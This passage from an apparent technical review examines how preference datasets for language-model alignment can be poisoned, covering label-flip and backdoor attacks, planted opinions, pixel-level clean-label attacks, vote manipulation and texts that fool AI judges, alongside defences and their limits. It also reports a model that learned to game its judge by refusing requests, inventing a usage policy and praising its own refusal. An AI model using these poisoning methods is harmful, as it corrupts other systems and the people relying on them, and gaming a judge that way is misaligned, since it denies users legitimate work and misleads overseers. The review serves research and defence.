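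On average over the random flips, this equals the loss on the true labels. However, it increases the required number of pairs by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε)², which is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

In a 2024 test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The corrected loss reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as training on clean data, while ordinary DPO reached 0.88. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, the corrected loss improved Llama-2-7b's win rate by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO.

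A targeted attack breaks the assumption that errors are spread evenly. Five bad labels in 100,000 give ε = 0.00005, so the correction does almost nothing. Knowing that a third of the labels on the topic are false would not help either. Setting ε = 1/3 turns the poisoned count of 7 to 8 into an effective 6 to 9, because the correction widens the lead of whichever answer has more labels, and the attack has given B the majority on this topic.

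*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows a much stronger attacker, who inspects the data and then changes any share ε of the pairs, including the features of the answers. When the data covers every direction in feature space, the paper's method first filters out unusual features. It then fits a reward model, keeps the 1 − ε share of pairs that are most probable under this model, refits the model, and repeats. Finally, it trains the policy with a reinforcement learning method that also tolerates corruption.

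The guarantee limits how far the policy's average reward can fall below the best achievable. With full coverage, the shortfall grows roughly in proportion to ε. Under weaker coverage assumptions, it grows with √ε or the fourth root of ε. The proofs apply to a simplified setting in which rewards and transitions between states are linear in known features. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) proves stronger guarantees for existing algorithms under this kind of corruption than earlier work did, and extends such guarantees to training that collects new preferences as it goes.

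For a rare topic, these guarantees are weaker than they look. The full-coverage bound divides ε by a constant that shrinks when the data covers some direction thinly. If ten pairs in 100,000 cover a topic, that constant is around 0.0001. Corrupting five of those ten makes ε 0.00005, and dividing it by the constant gives about 0.5, which is the corrupted share of the topic's pairs. An average score over all prompts can also stay high while the answers on one rare topic are completely reversed.

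A more recent defence deals directly with chosen label flips. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use the fixed shift βv against the attacker. Its length is the same whichever answer carries the winning label, so a defender can rank all pairs by how much harm a flip could do, without knowing which labels are false. Their Trim-K method deletes the K pairs at the top of the ranking. For any attack with at most K flips among N pairs, they prove that

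error in the gradient ≤ (error from deleting clean pairs) + Kδ / (N − K)

where δ is the largest possible shift among the pairs that remain. A softer version keeps the top pairs but gives them less weight.

Yang and colleagues tested the defence on 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford dataset with 30% of the labels flipped, and measured how far the resulting policy diverged from one trained on clean data. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest possible shifts, trimming cut the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and the softer version cut it to 0.064. This case favours the defence, which uses the same ranking as the attack and so deletes essentially the pairs that the attacker flipped. Against the greedy attack from their earlier paper, trimming combined with a penalty on large changes gave a divergence of 0.118, only 9.3% better than the penalty alone.

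The defence also deletes 48,000 pairs in this test, and under the greedy attack many of them are uncorrupted. When the attacker flips fewer labels, losing good data can do more harm than the attack. The defender must also choose K in advance, and the guarantee fails if the attacker flips more than K labels. A small error in the total gradient does not ensure a small error on every topic. The bound on the final weights grows when the data covers some direction thinly, as does the bound of Mandal and colleagues.

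### Limits of the theory

All of these attacks assume some control over labels. An attacker who can only write forum comments or web pages lacks that control and so needs more pairs. If the attacker's preferred answers win 60% of their comparisons, each planted pair adds a net 0.2 wins on average, so overturning a lead of four takes about 21 pairs instead of five. If the answers win only half the time, adding more pairs does not change the lead on average. None of the bounds above measure how hard it is to write clean-label answers that win often enough.

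In a neural network whose layers all change during training, flipping a label still shifts the DPO gradient by an exact amount. However, the log-linear model's v becomes a difference between two gradients that depend on the current weights. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai show that an attacker can calculate the shifts at the target weights, but that cancelling the gradient there no longer ensures that training reaches those weights. In RLHF with a linear reward model, the shift stays fixed during reward model training, but the DPO theorems don't cover the reinforcement learning that follows.

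The attack calculations assume that every corrupted comparison reaches the training run. If a filter removes 90% of the planted pairs at random, the attacker must submit ten times as many. The construction by Nika and colleagues repeats one pair many times, so removing duplicates, as the Skywork team did with its public data, would leave a single copy. An attacker could reword the copies, but each new version would have to keep nearly the same feature difference and still pass as an ordinary comparison.

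## Experiments that alter preference datasets directly

The bounds in the previous section rest on simplified models. To see how corrupted pairs affect a whole language model, researchers have edited public preference datasets and trained models on them. These experiments assume the attacker can already write to the dataset, so they cover only the last step of the attack, from a poisoned dataset to a changed model.

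### Flipped labels and reinforcement learning

The earliest of these experiments date from 2023 and used models that are now old. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, to make LLaMA-7B write longer answers, which cost more where companies charge by the token. Their method, RankPoison, first finds pairs in which the chosen answer is the shorter one. It then keeps those whose two answers get similar scores from a clean reward model, so that a flip does little harm to safety, and flips the ones with the largest difference in length.

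They then trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, compared with 74 when they picked the flips at random from pairs with a shorter chosen answer. The poisoned model wrote a longer answer than the clean model on 73% of prompts, against 57% for random flips. Two equally wordy models would each write the longer answer about half the time, so random flips had only a slight effect. Random flips also damaged safety more, raising the share of harmful answers from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for RankPoison. Length is easy to target, though, because it already differs in almost every pair of answers.

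Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, attempted a harder attack, in which a secret word makes a safety-trained model comply with any harmful request. They took about 42,500 comparisons from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, added the word to some prompts and flipped the labels of those pairs. They then trained LLaMA-2 reward models and assistants.

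The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 212 poisoned pairs, or 0.5% of the data, the 7-billion-parameter version scored the safer answer higher in 43% of test pairs containing the word, down from 73%. With 5% of the data poisoned, the figure fell to 28%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a standard test would not have revealed the attack.

Backdooring the finished assistant required about ten times as much poison. The backdoor appeared at a poisoning rate of 5% in both the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models. At 3%, it worked only if the researchers doubled the length of the reinforcement learning or restricted the poison to one topic, murder. When they restricted the poison to murder, the backdoor spread little to other harmful topics.

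This gap probably arises because the secret word enters reinforcement learning only through the prompts, which Rando and Tramèr reused from the poisoned dataset. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, one prompt in 200 contains the word, so the assistant rarely receives a corrupted reward. The signal is also weak, because a reward model with 43% accuracy favours the harmful answer in only 57% of pairs. If a developer used new prompts for reinforcement learning, the assistant might never see the word.

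### Planted opinions in Reddit data

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make models praise or criticize a chosen target in answers to ordinary questions, with no secret trigger word. Their six targets included Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. They used a language model, PaLM 2, to rewrite good answers so that each mentioned the target in the desired tone. Most of the inserted pairs ranked a rewritten answer above either an originally rejected answer or one that expressed the opposite opinion. The researchers added 3,500 pairs to the Stanford dataset built from Reddit votes (1% of its size) and 2,000 pairs to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data (4.6%).

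Poisoning increased how often the reward models scored the planted answer above the original best answer, from 65% to 90% of the Reddit comparisons and from 22% to 88% of the Anthropic ones. The rate for the clean model was higher on Reddit, perhaps because PaLM 2 wrote better than most commenters. Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed on either dataset.

Baumgärtner and colleagues had the language model FLAN-T5 XXL write 32 answers to each prompt, then trained it on the answer with the highest reward. One round of this doubled the frequency of the desired opinion in most of the experiments, and further rounds generally raised it more.

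But the poison also reached the assistant through an earlier stage, when the researchers fine-tuned it on chosen answers, including the planted ones. In the Reddit version, 2,000 planted answers joined about 39,000 real ones, a poisoning rate of 5.1% rather than 1%. The attack weakened when the reward model and the assistant learned from separate data, which suggests that this overlap matters. The real answers in the fine-tuning data were the comments with the most upvotes, so a Reddit user would have had to write the top comment in thousands of threads to match the experiment.

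### Selecting the pairs that matter most to DPO

In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) repeated the secret-word attack with DPO on the same Anthropic data, using three models of about 7 billion parameters each. The attack needed 4% to 5% of the data when they poisoned random pairs, about as much as with PPO, but only 0.5% when they selected the pairs. The common claim that DPO needs less poison than reinforcement learning therefore holds only when the attacker can choose pairs well.

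To choose which pairs to poison, they trained a model with DPO on clean data and selected the pairs where it most strongly favoured the chosen answer. The log-linear model from the previous section helps explain why this works. A pair has a large score gap after clean training if its feature difference v points strongly along the path that training took. Flipping its label pushes the weights back along that path, which undoes more of the safety training than flipping other pairs would.

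GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the resulting answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, Llama 2's answers scored 3.4 with either 0.5% selected poison or 4% random poison, and 2.3 with 0.5% random poison. After only two passes, 0.5% selected poison scored 2.1, barely above the 2.0 for random poison, so the advantage of selecting poison depends on long training. A smaller β also strengthened the attack.

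Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar selection against their reward models and found that it worked about as well as random choice. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two separate learning stages of RLHF weaken this kind of attack, but they didn't test the explanation. Selection also requires knowledge of the model, because the most influential pairs differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their most influential 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 had almost none in common with either.

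Making a model generally harmful without a secret word took far more poison, about 25% of the data even when the flipped comparisons were specially selected. Baumgärtner and colleagues needed at most 5% to plant an opinion about one company. Much of the difference may come from the number of honest comparisons that bear on the target. Almost every pair in the harmlessness data opposes general harmfulness, but Tesla appears in only 56 of the 160,800 chosen answers in Anthropic's combined training data, so few of them would oppose a planted opinion about Tesla.

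### How the results vary across 22 models

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the same attacks on 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of their eight scenarios aim to make a model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration when the prompt ends with a short everyday question, the trigger. The other four aim to make the model's answers less helpful, truthful, honest or faithful to instructions when the same trigger appears. The researchers trained the models with DPO and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

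For the first type of attack, GPT-4o-mini edited the chosen answers in 3% of Anthropic's pairs (about 4,800) to include the name. A separate reward model still scored the edited answers above the rejected ones on average, so most of the labels remained defensible. But some edits were absurd, such as one that mentioned Starbucks in reply to a user who talked about killing someone. For the attacks on quality, the researchers flipped 5% of the labels in UltraFeedback, another public dataset. They chose pairs whose answers were similar overall but differed in the targeted quality.

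The table compares the poisoned models with clean ones. The third column gives the average rise in the share of triggered answers that mention the planted name, and the fourth gives the average fall in quality scores.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Rise in mentions (percentage points) | Fall in quality (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 3 | 15.7 | 27.4 |
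| Qwen-2.5 | 7 | 31.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 14 | 78.3 | 30.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 32 | 54.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama-2 | 7 | 66.9 | 20.2 |
| Llama-2 | 13 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 | 2.3 | 24.1 |
| Yi-1.5 | 9 | 0.7 | 26.9 |

Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Larger Qwen-2.5 models tended to mention the planted name more often, while larger Llama-2 and Yi-1.5 models mentioned it less often. Quality fell more in larger models in all three families, but those models also started with higher scores. In the helpfulness attack, the smallest Qwen-2.5 model and the 14-billion-parameter one each lost about four-fifths of their clean score. Truthfulness and honesty fell much less than helpfulness in every model.

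Results also varied within a single model. The attack made Llama-3-8B mention Trump in an additional 86% of answers but Tesla in only 6%. Changing the trigger raised the figure for Tesla to 97%. Phrases that stood out from the rest of the prompt usually worked best, and a common polite word achieved only 7%. This puts an attacker who has to rely on words people ordinarily use at a disadvantage.

To study the amount of poison, Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate r from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of f, the share of answers that mention the name. For Tesla and the model Qwen-1.5-14B, they obtained

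log f = 154r − 7.36

They take such fits as evidence that even minimal poison can change a model substantially. But according to this formula, a poisoning rate of 0.1% raises the share of answers containing mentions only from about 0.06% to 0.07%, a factor of 1.17. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the formula predicts mentions in 6.5% of answers, although the same model reached 65% in the main experiment. At 5%, it predicts an impossible 140%. The fit shows that mentions increase more than proportionally with the poisoning rate, but it is a poor predictor of how much poison an attacker needs.

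Fu and colleagues also tested the corrected DPO loss that Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan designed for randomly flipped labels. On Llama-2-7B, quality fell by an average of 28.6 points with the correction and 30.0 without it. The correction did little against deliberately chosen flips, as the theory suggests.

The effect can also spread to triggers that never appeared in training. In one experiment, every training prompt stated a current year, and the researchers poisoned pairs dated 2024 and 2025 but left those dated 2022 and 2023 clean. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. Among years absent from training, it scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, but 63 for 2020 and 2021. The model had learned something closer to "2024 or later" than a list of two years. A similar test with version numbers gave the same pattern. A search for known triggers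 could therefore miss part of a backdoor, although dating every training prompt made the boundary unusually easy to learn.

### Why a preferred answer may never appear

Some recent DPO results are much weaker. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues poisoned 10% of the preference pairs to make models speak badly of AI whenever a prompt concerned it. The chosen answer expressed a negative view of AI, and the rejected one gave similar information without it. On new prompts about AI, the share of negative answers rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to only 7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

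Yet both models had learned almost all of the planted preferences. After training, Pythia gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than the other answer in 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, up from 6.5%. Qwen did so in 99.6%, up from 1.3%.

DPO trains a model to make one answer more likely relative to another, which can leave the preferred answer rare. Suppose a model gives the negative answer a probability of 1%, the neutral one 10%, and all other answers 89%. After DPO training that favors the negative answer, the figures might be 2%, 1% and 97%. The DPO loss has fallen because the negative answer is now twice as likely as the neutral one instead of a tenth as likely, but a user would still see it only once in 50 answers. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on the negative answer can lower the loss only by making that answer more probable.

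Poor generalisation may be a second reason for the gap. Wu and colleagues measured the ranking on training pairs but the answers on new prompts, and they don't report how the models ranked pairs outside the training data. They also ran each test only once.

In their main experiments, they fine-tuned models on example answers, of which 2% to 10% were poisoned, and reached success rates of 82% to 100%. Those tests involved other models and tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of the training method. Fu and colleagues made a closer comparison by moving their name-planting attack from DPO to the earlier fine-tuning stage. The average rise in mentions went from 4 to 86 percentage points in Phi-2 and from 43 to 95 in Llama-3-8B. Reusing chosen answers as fine-tuning examples, as in the *Best-of-Venom* experiment, may therefore give an attacker more influence than the preference comparisons do.

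### Correct labels and altered images

In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (October 2026) tested a clean-label attack on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They kept all the questions, answers and labels correct and changed only the images, shifting each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard to see.

In one task, the attacker wants the model to identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The poisoned pairs contain slightly altered photographs of Biden, with a description of Biden as the chosen answer and one of Trump as the rejected answer. The alterations make these pairs affect training as if they contained photographs of Trump.

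To find the right alterations, the attacker calculates two gradients on the starting model. The first, g_t, is the gradient of the margin by which the model favours the correct answer on real photographs of Trump. The second, g_p, is the gradient of the DPO loss on the poisoned pairs. The attacker then adjusts the pixels to maximize

similarity = (g_t · g_p) / (|g_t| |g_p|)

The closer this value is to 1, the more a training step that reduces the DPO loss also reduces the margin on Trump photographs. The attacker ranks the finished pairs by their predicted effect on that margin and submits the highest-ranked ones.

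Jian and Yang added the pairs to about 12,300 clean ones and trained Qwen3-VL-2B with DPO. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer on new, unaltered images.

| Attacker's goal | Poisoning rate | Random pixel changes | Calculated pixel changes | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify Trump as Biden | 2% | 2.5% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
| Call a red car blue | 5% | 0% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
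| Call a red traffic light green | 2% | 1.0% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

The correctly labelled attack was about as strong as flipping labels, and accuracy on photographs of Biden, blue cars and green lights stayed high. These three tasks plant factual errors rather than values. A fourth, which makes the model present junk food as healthy, is closer to a slant. It succeeded in 97% of cases with 2% poison in Qwen3-VL-2B, but only 48.5% in the larger InternVL3.5-8B.

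These results depend on knowing the starting model. When Jian and Yang used images made for Qwen3-VL-2B to poison three other models, the success rate in the first three tasks fell to between 12.5% and 59%. The method also doesn't directly apply to text, because words can't change by imperceptible amounts as pixels can.

### What these attacks require

All of these attackers have more control than someone who can only vote on answers. Most change prompts, answers or labels in thousands of existing pairs, or insert new pairs. Jian and Yang's attacker submits complete pairs with correct labels. A photographer who posted an altered picture online would not choose the question or the two answers that later accompany it.

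The most efficient attacks also need technical access. Wang and colleagues use a clean reward model to choose which preference labels to flip, and Pathmanathan and colleagues use a clean copy of the trained assistant. A dataset publisher could prepare both models if the developer builds on an open model, but would have to guess if the developer uses a private one.

The largest language model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and many of the experiments train only the small set of weights that LoRA adds. Vulnerability rises with size in some model families and falls in others, so the results are not a sound basis for predicting how the largest current models would respond.

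Most of the main experiments leave the poisoned data unfiltered, and the few filters that researchers tried had mixed results. A filter used by Fu and colleagues reduced Llama-3-8B's loss of helpfulness from 48 points to 8, but it discarded the 90% of pairs with the lowest scores for following instructions. Pathmanathan and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest training loss, a common sign of bad labels, but missed most of the poisoned pairs. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs that had been specially selected, but few of those chosen at random.

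## Experiments that influence preference data through votes and generated answers

The attackers in the previous section could edit preference pairs or submit their own. Most outsiders can do neither, but they may still be able to vote on a chatbot's answers, affect the text that a model later generates, or write material that an AI judge reads. Researchers have tested each of these separately.

### Teaching a model false claims with upvotes

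Hillel and colleagues tested whether an ordinary chatbot user can plant a false claim by voting on answers. They cite OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update as evidence that developers retrain models on such feedback. The user can't write the answers, so the user prompts the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvotes the false statement when it appears and downvotes the true one.

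The random choice also makes each vote more effective. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p = σ(s), where s is the gap between its internal scores for the two answers. An upvote trains the model to increase log p, which changes with s at the rate 1 − p. If the model already gives the false answer 99% of the time, an upvote has almost nothing left to change. If it gives the false answer 1% of the time, an upvote has a strong effect, but the user has to ask about 100 times to get the chance. Multiplying the chance of seeing the false answer by the effect of upvoting it gives

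expected effect per request = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01, or 25 times less, at p = 0.01 or 0.99. Hillel and colleagues instead say the attack picks prompts where the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model starts near zero. But the two models are identical at the start, so the ratio is exactly zero for every prompt and can't explain why some prompts work better than others. When the researchers tried the random-choice request, GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%.

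The training experiments used a script instead of live users. It assembled 200 poisoned examples, with their prompts, answers and votes, and mixed them with 1,800 ordinary ones from UltraFeedback. The researchers then trained Zephyr-7B, mostly with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. Afterwards they asked the model ordinary questions, without the random-choice request. The table shows how often it gave the attacker's answer.

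| Planted content | Training method | Choosing between two options | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | KTO | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | Almost no change |
| False financial news | KTO | 81%, up from 34% | Almost no change |
| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animals | DPO | 11% | 5% |

The figure for invented animals was 51% when the poisoned prompts contained only the random-choice request, and 65% when they also contained the question the researchers later asked. Guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version made the model stop rejecting the claim but did not make it accept the claim.

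The votes mostly failed to plant facts in open-ended answers, which are a better guide to what users would see. With 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000, the model answered as it had before. With 5,000 among 10,000, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that changing a model's existing knowledge is harder than strengthening an existing behavior, such as writing code that skips a security check. That may be part of the reason. But when they let the attacker insert false answers directly beneath the plain question, 200 poisoned examples among 2,000 were enough for the model to give the false claim in 93% of open-ended answers. The model could therefore learn invented facts from this kind of training, and the votes failed mainly because a preference learned inside the random-choice request didn't carry over to the plain question.

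None of the experiments tested a slant towards a brand or a politician. Such a slant might behave more like the insecure code, since a model can already praise either.

The results for DPO are also weak. Hillel and colleagues call them comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below 51% or 65%. Wu and colleagues likewise found that DPO made models rank planted answers higher without producing them very often. So a developer who trains on pairs may be less exposed to this attack than one who trains directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. This experiment doesn't cover Meta's chatbot pipeline, which first trains a reward model to predict users' hearts instead of training on the hearts directly.

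In the financial news experiment, the researchers also varied the amount of ordinary data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. However, the ordinary examples came from a general chat dataset, and few would concern the stock market or the Federal Reserve. As in the earlier example with ten comparisons on a narrow topic, unrelated data does little to counteract the poisoned examples. Honest votes on the same questions could do much more, but the experiment included none.

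A voter can skew a preference dataset without casting a false vote. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) considers an attacker who wants to raise one model's ranking on Arena, the public site where users compare models. The attacker finds the language in which that model does best against its rivals and submits prompts only in that language. To simulate this, the researchers added up to 10,000 copies of real comparisons in the chosen language, or about 10% of the dataset. Each added vote matches a real user's judgement, so rechecking the labels wouldn't reveal the attack. According to the paper, prompts collected this way would also favour similar models in later evaluations that reuse them. The researchers measured the effect on rankings but didn't train a model on the votes.

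### When the better answer is also the biased one

Honest raters can also reinforce a bias if the biased answers are the better ones. Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering, and a small calculation shows why comparisons allow it. Suppose a reward model scores an answer as

r = a · q + b · k

where q is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a poor one, and k is 1 if the answer contains a certain keyword and 0 otherwise. If every comparison sets a good answer with the keyword against a poor one without it, the score gap is always a + b. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on that gap, so a = 3 and b = 0 fit the data exactly as well as a = 1 and b = 2. The second reward model gives the keyword a bonus of 2 that no rater intended. To rule this out, the data would need comparisons in which quality and the keyword come apart, such as two equally good answers of which only one contains it.

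To create this situation, Hahm and colleagues trained a bias into Qwen2.5-7B. They had GPT-4.1-mini write good answers containing the word "AI" and poor answers without it, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to produce both kinds whenever a common phrase appeared in the prompt. The bias didn't come from planted documents, and the researchers leave open whether such a correlation arises in ordinary training.

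The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each preference pair used the best answer as the chosen one and the worst as the rejected one. In 41% of the pairs only the chosen answer contained the keyword, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. People who repeated the ranking produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79% of the time, so it was not favoring the word itself.

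The reward model nevertheless learned to favour the keyword. Given new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer containing "AI" higher in 77% of cases. Before preference training, 19% of the language model's answers contained the word, and after training with either PPO or DPO, nearly all did.

The researchers also used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the software keeps the one with the highest reward. This amplified nine other biases they had trained in the same way, including sexism, praise of Tesla and self-preservation. They also varied the link between the keyword and quality. The table gives the share of selected answers that contained the keyword.

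| Link between keyword and quality | One answer | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, when the phrase is in the prompt | 20% | 60% |
| Strong, on all prompts | 45% | 97% |
| Weak | 11% | 33% |
| Negligible | – | No increase |

When the link was weak, answers with the keyword were only slightly better, but their share still tripled. Pairs in which only the chosen answer had the keyword still outnumbered pairs in which only the rejected answer had it by more than 30 to 1. There was no amplification when the link was removed.

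A clean reward model doesn't solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four public reward models that prefer answers without the keyword when the content is similar, and best-of-N sampling still increased the bias. If a share p of a model's answers are both good and biased and all the others are poor, choosing the best of N by quality alone returns a biased answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

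For p = 0.45, this is 70% with two answers and 91% with four. The researchers measured 65% and 82% in the version with a strong link on all prompts, which used a reward model trained on the biased pairs.

Another test is more relevant to an attacker who can influence only the preference data. The researchers trained two ordinary models, whose use of the keyword wasn't linked to answer quality, with PPO against reward models built from the biased comparisons. At the checkpoints with the best answers, keyword use had risen from 10% to 21% in Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% in Llama-3.2-3B. Biased comparisons alone therefore increased keyword use, but much less than when the model's own answers carried the bias. In a further test with best-of-N sampling, amplification appeared when 5% of the preference pairs linked the keyword to the better answer and the rest came from Anthropic's data.

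Methods designed to make reward models more robust reduced the bias only by reducing quality too. InfoRM and RRM limited the keyword to 59% and 67% of answers, but the resulting models beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. The model trained with WARM beat it more than 90% of the time but used the keyword in every answer. Collecting new comparisons after each round of training suppressed the bias by the fifth round. By then, both answers in most new pairs contained the keyword, so it no longer distinguished winners from losers. Quality also improved more slowly.

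An outsider might be able to attach a slant to the better answers by planting it in web pages used to write them. In the traditional Chinese medicine dataset, only the chosen answers drew on web pages, so a slant in those pages would appear almost entirely on the chosen side. Hahm and colleagues had to build that correlation by hand. Neither team tested whether planted pages could produce it.

### Why poison rarely spreads through synthetic data

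Language models write many of the answers in preference datasets, so a poisoned model might pass the poison to models trained on its output. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on data with 2% poison and had it answer ordinary prompts, producing the kind of synthetic data that another developer might train on. Separate attacks made the model praise Donald Trump, repeat a false value for a mathematical constant, or recommend a particular company, and others were backdoors.

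Liang and colleagues found that poison usually made up less than 0.1% of the synthetic data, although individual tests ranged from 0% to 1.1%. The attacks had often worked on the poisoned model, but the prompts used to generate the synthetic data seldom triggered the planted behaviour. In Anthropic's preference data, for instance, only 0.23% of about 160,800 prompts concerned the poisoned topic. The attacker doesn't choose the second developer's prompts, so adding more poison of the same kind doesn't help.

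The poison spreads much better if the attacker embeds it in otherwise ordinary training examples on unrelated subjects. The model then learns to insert the planted message when nobody has asked about it. In the Trump test, most versions of this method placed the message in between 23% and 86% of the synthetic answers, compared with 0.2% for standard poisoning. But the method often made the original attack less successful, and messages in irrelevant places are easier to notice. A simple detector of sudden changes in the text's predictability caught 87% of crudely inserted messages, but only about 30% of those that another language model had blended into the surrounding text.

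These experiments concern fine-tuning, in which a model imitates whole answers. In preference data, a message that appears in both answers cancels out. If a share q of generated answers contain the message independently of one another, the share of pairs in which exactly one answer contains it is

2q(1 − q)

This gives 0.2% of pairs for q = 0.1%, 50% for q = 50% and 24% for q = 86%. Even in those pairs, an irrelevant political remark may well make an answer worse, so an honest rater would pick the other one and train the model against the message. To spread through synthetic preference data, a message must therefore appear often and accompany better answers. If developers reuse the chosen answers for fine-tuning, the second requirement would no longer apply to any planted message that a chosen answer happens to contain.

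Attacks through synthetic data can also affect other parts of a safety system. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that submitted material can corrupt the synthetic data used to train a safety classifier.

### AI judges misled by the answers they read

When an AI judge supplies the label, the answers can influence the verdict. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) noticed this after a training run collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. A judge based on Qwen2.5-72B was supposed to check the solutions of the model being trained against reference answers. The model had learned to write only a short opening phrase, with no solution, and the judge kept accepting it.

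The researchers then gave several judges ten nearly empty answers, some just a single punctuation mark. On a benchmark covering many subjects, Llama-3-70B accepted these as correct 66% of the time on average and GPT-4o 10%, while o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%. Larger judges were often more vulnerable than smaller ones. Adding 20,000 answer openings with no content, labelled as wrong, to a judge's 160,000 training examples brought its acceptance rate close to zero.

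*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) used an automated search to find more such texts, which fooled judges over 90% of the time in 22 of 24 test conditions. Five of ten training runs on a mathematics benchmark collapsed in a similar way with an ordinary judge, but none did with a judge trained to resist the texts the search found. Both papers study judges that decide whether a single answer is correct. Comparing an empty answer with a complete one would be a much easier task.

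More elaborate answers can also fool a judge in direct comparisons. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta and Yale trained Llama-3.1-8B against a small judge that reasons before scoring. The model learned to raise its scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and adding an assessment that praised its own refusal. GPT-4.1 preferred these answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. The researchers had already added a rule to the training judge's instructions to discourage such tricks.

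The model learned this strategy through reinforcement learning, and nobody planted it. But it shows that text inside an answer can sway a judge more capable than the model that wrote the answer. Someone who contributes answers to a public dataset could include similar text, hoping that a developer will later relabel the dataset with AI judges. The attacker would have to find effective wording without the feedback that this model received from thousands of scored attempts.

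### Examples and instructions that change a judge's verdicts

Judge models also receive labelled examples, which developers may draw from a source corpus. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, gave a Llama-3.1-8B judge four examples before asking it to accept or reject answers to questions about videos. They changed only the examples. When three of the four were labelled "accept", the judge accepted 86% of answers on one benchmark and 83% on another, while human reviewers had accepted 57% and 64%. When three were labelled "reject", the judge's acceptance rate stayed within two percentage points of the reviewers' rate.

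Ahmad and colleagues think this judge already leans towards acceptance, so the first set of examples strengthens that tendency while the second only offsets it. The evidence is thin because they tested only one set of four examples with mostly "accept" labels, and that set also had a different mix of question types. Showing the judge a single example had a weaker effect in the same direction.

General leniency matters less when a judge compares two answers, because it helps both. To change the winner, the examples would have to favour a feature that only one answer has. The Skywork team's pipeline could in principle allow this, since it fetches examples that resemble the pair under review. However, Ahmad and colleagues didn't test either comparisons or examples chosen for their topic.

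An attacker might instead poison the data used to train the judge. *BadJudge* (2025) tested this on judges that compare two answers, using a rare word as the trigger. The attack raised the trigger's success rate from 23% to 95% with full access, but only from 19% to 31% with minimal access. Triggers based on writing style or sentence structure succeeded less often after training than before, at every level of access. The judges also became much less accurate on clean comparisons, which a developer would probably notice. Showing the fully compromised judge some examples when it judged restored its accuracy but left the attack's success rate at 94%.

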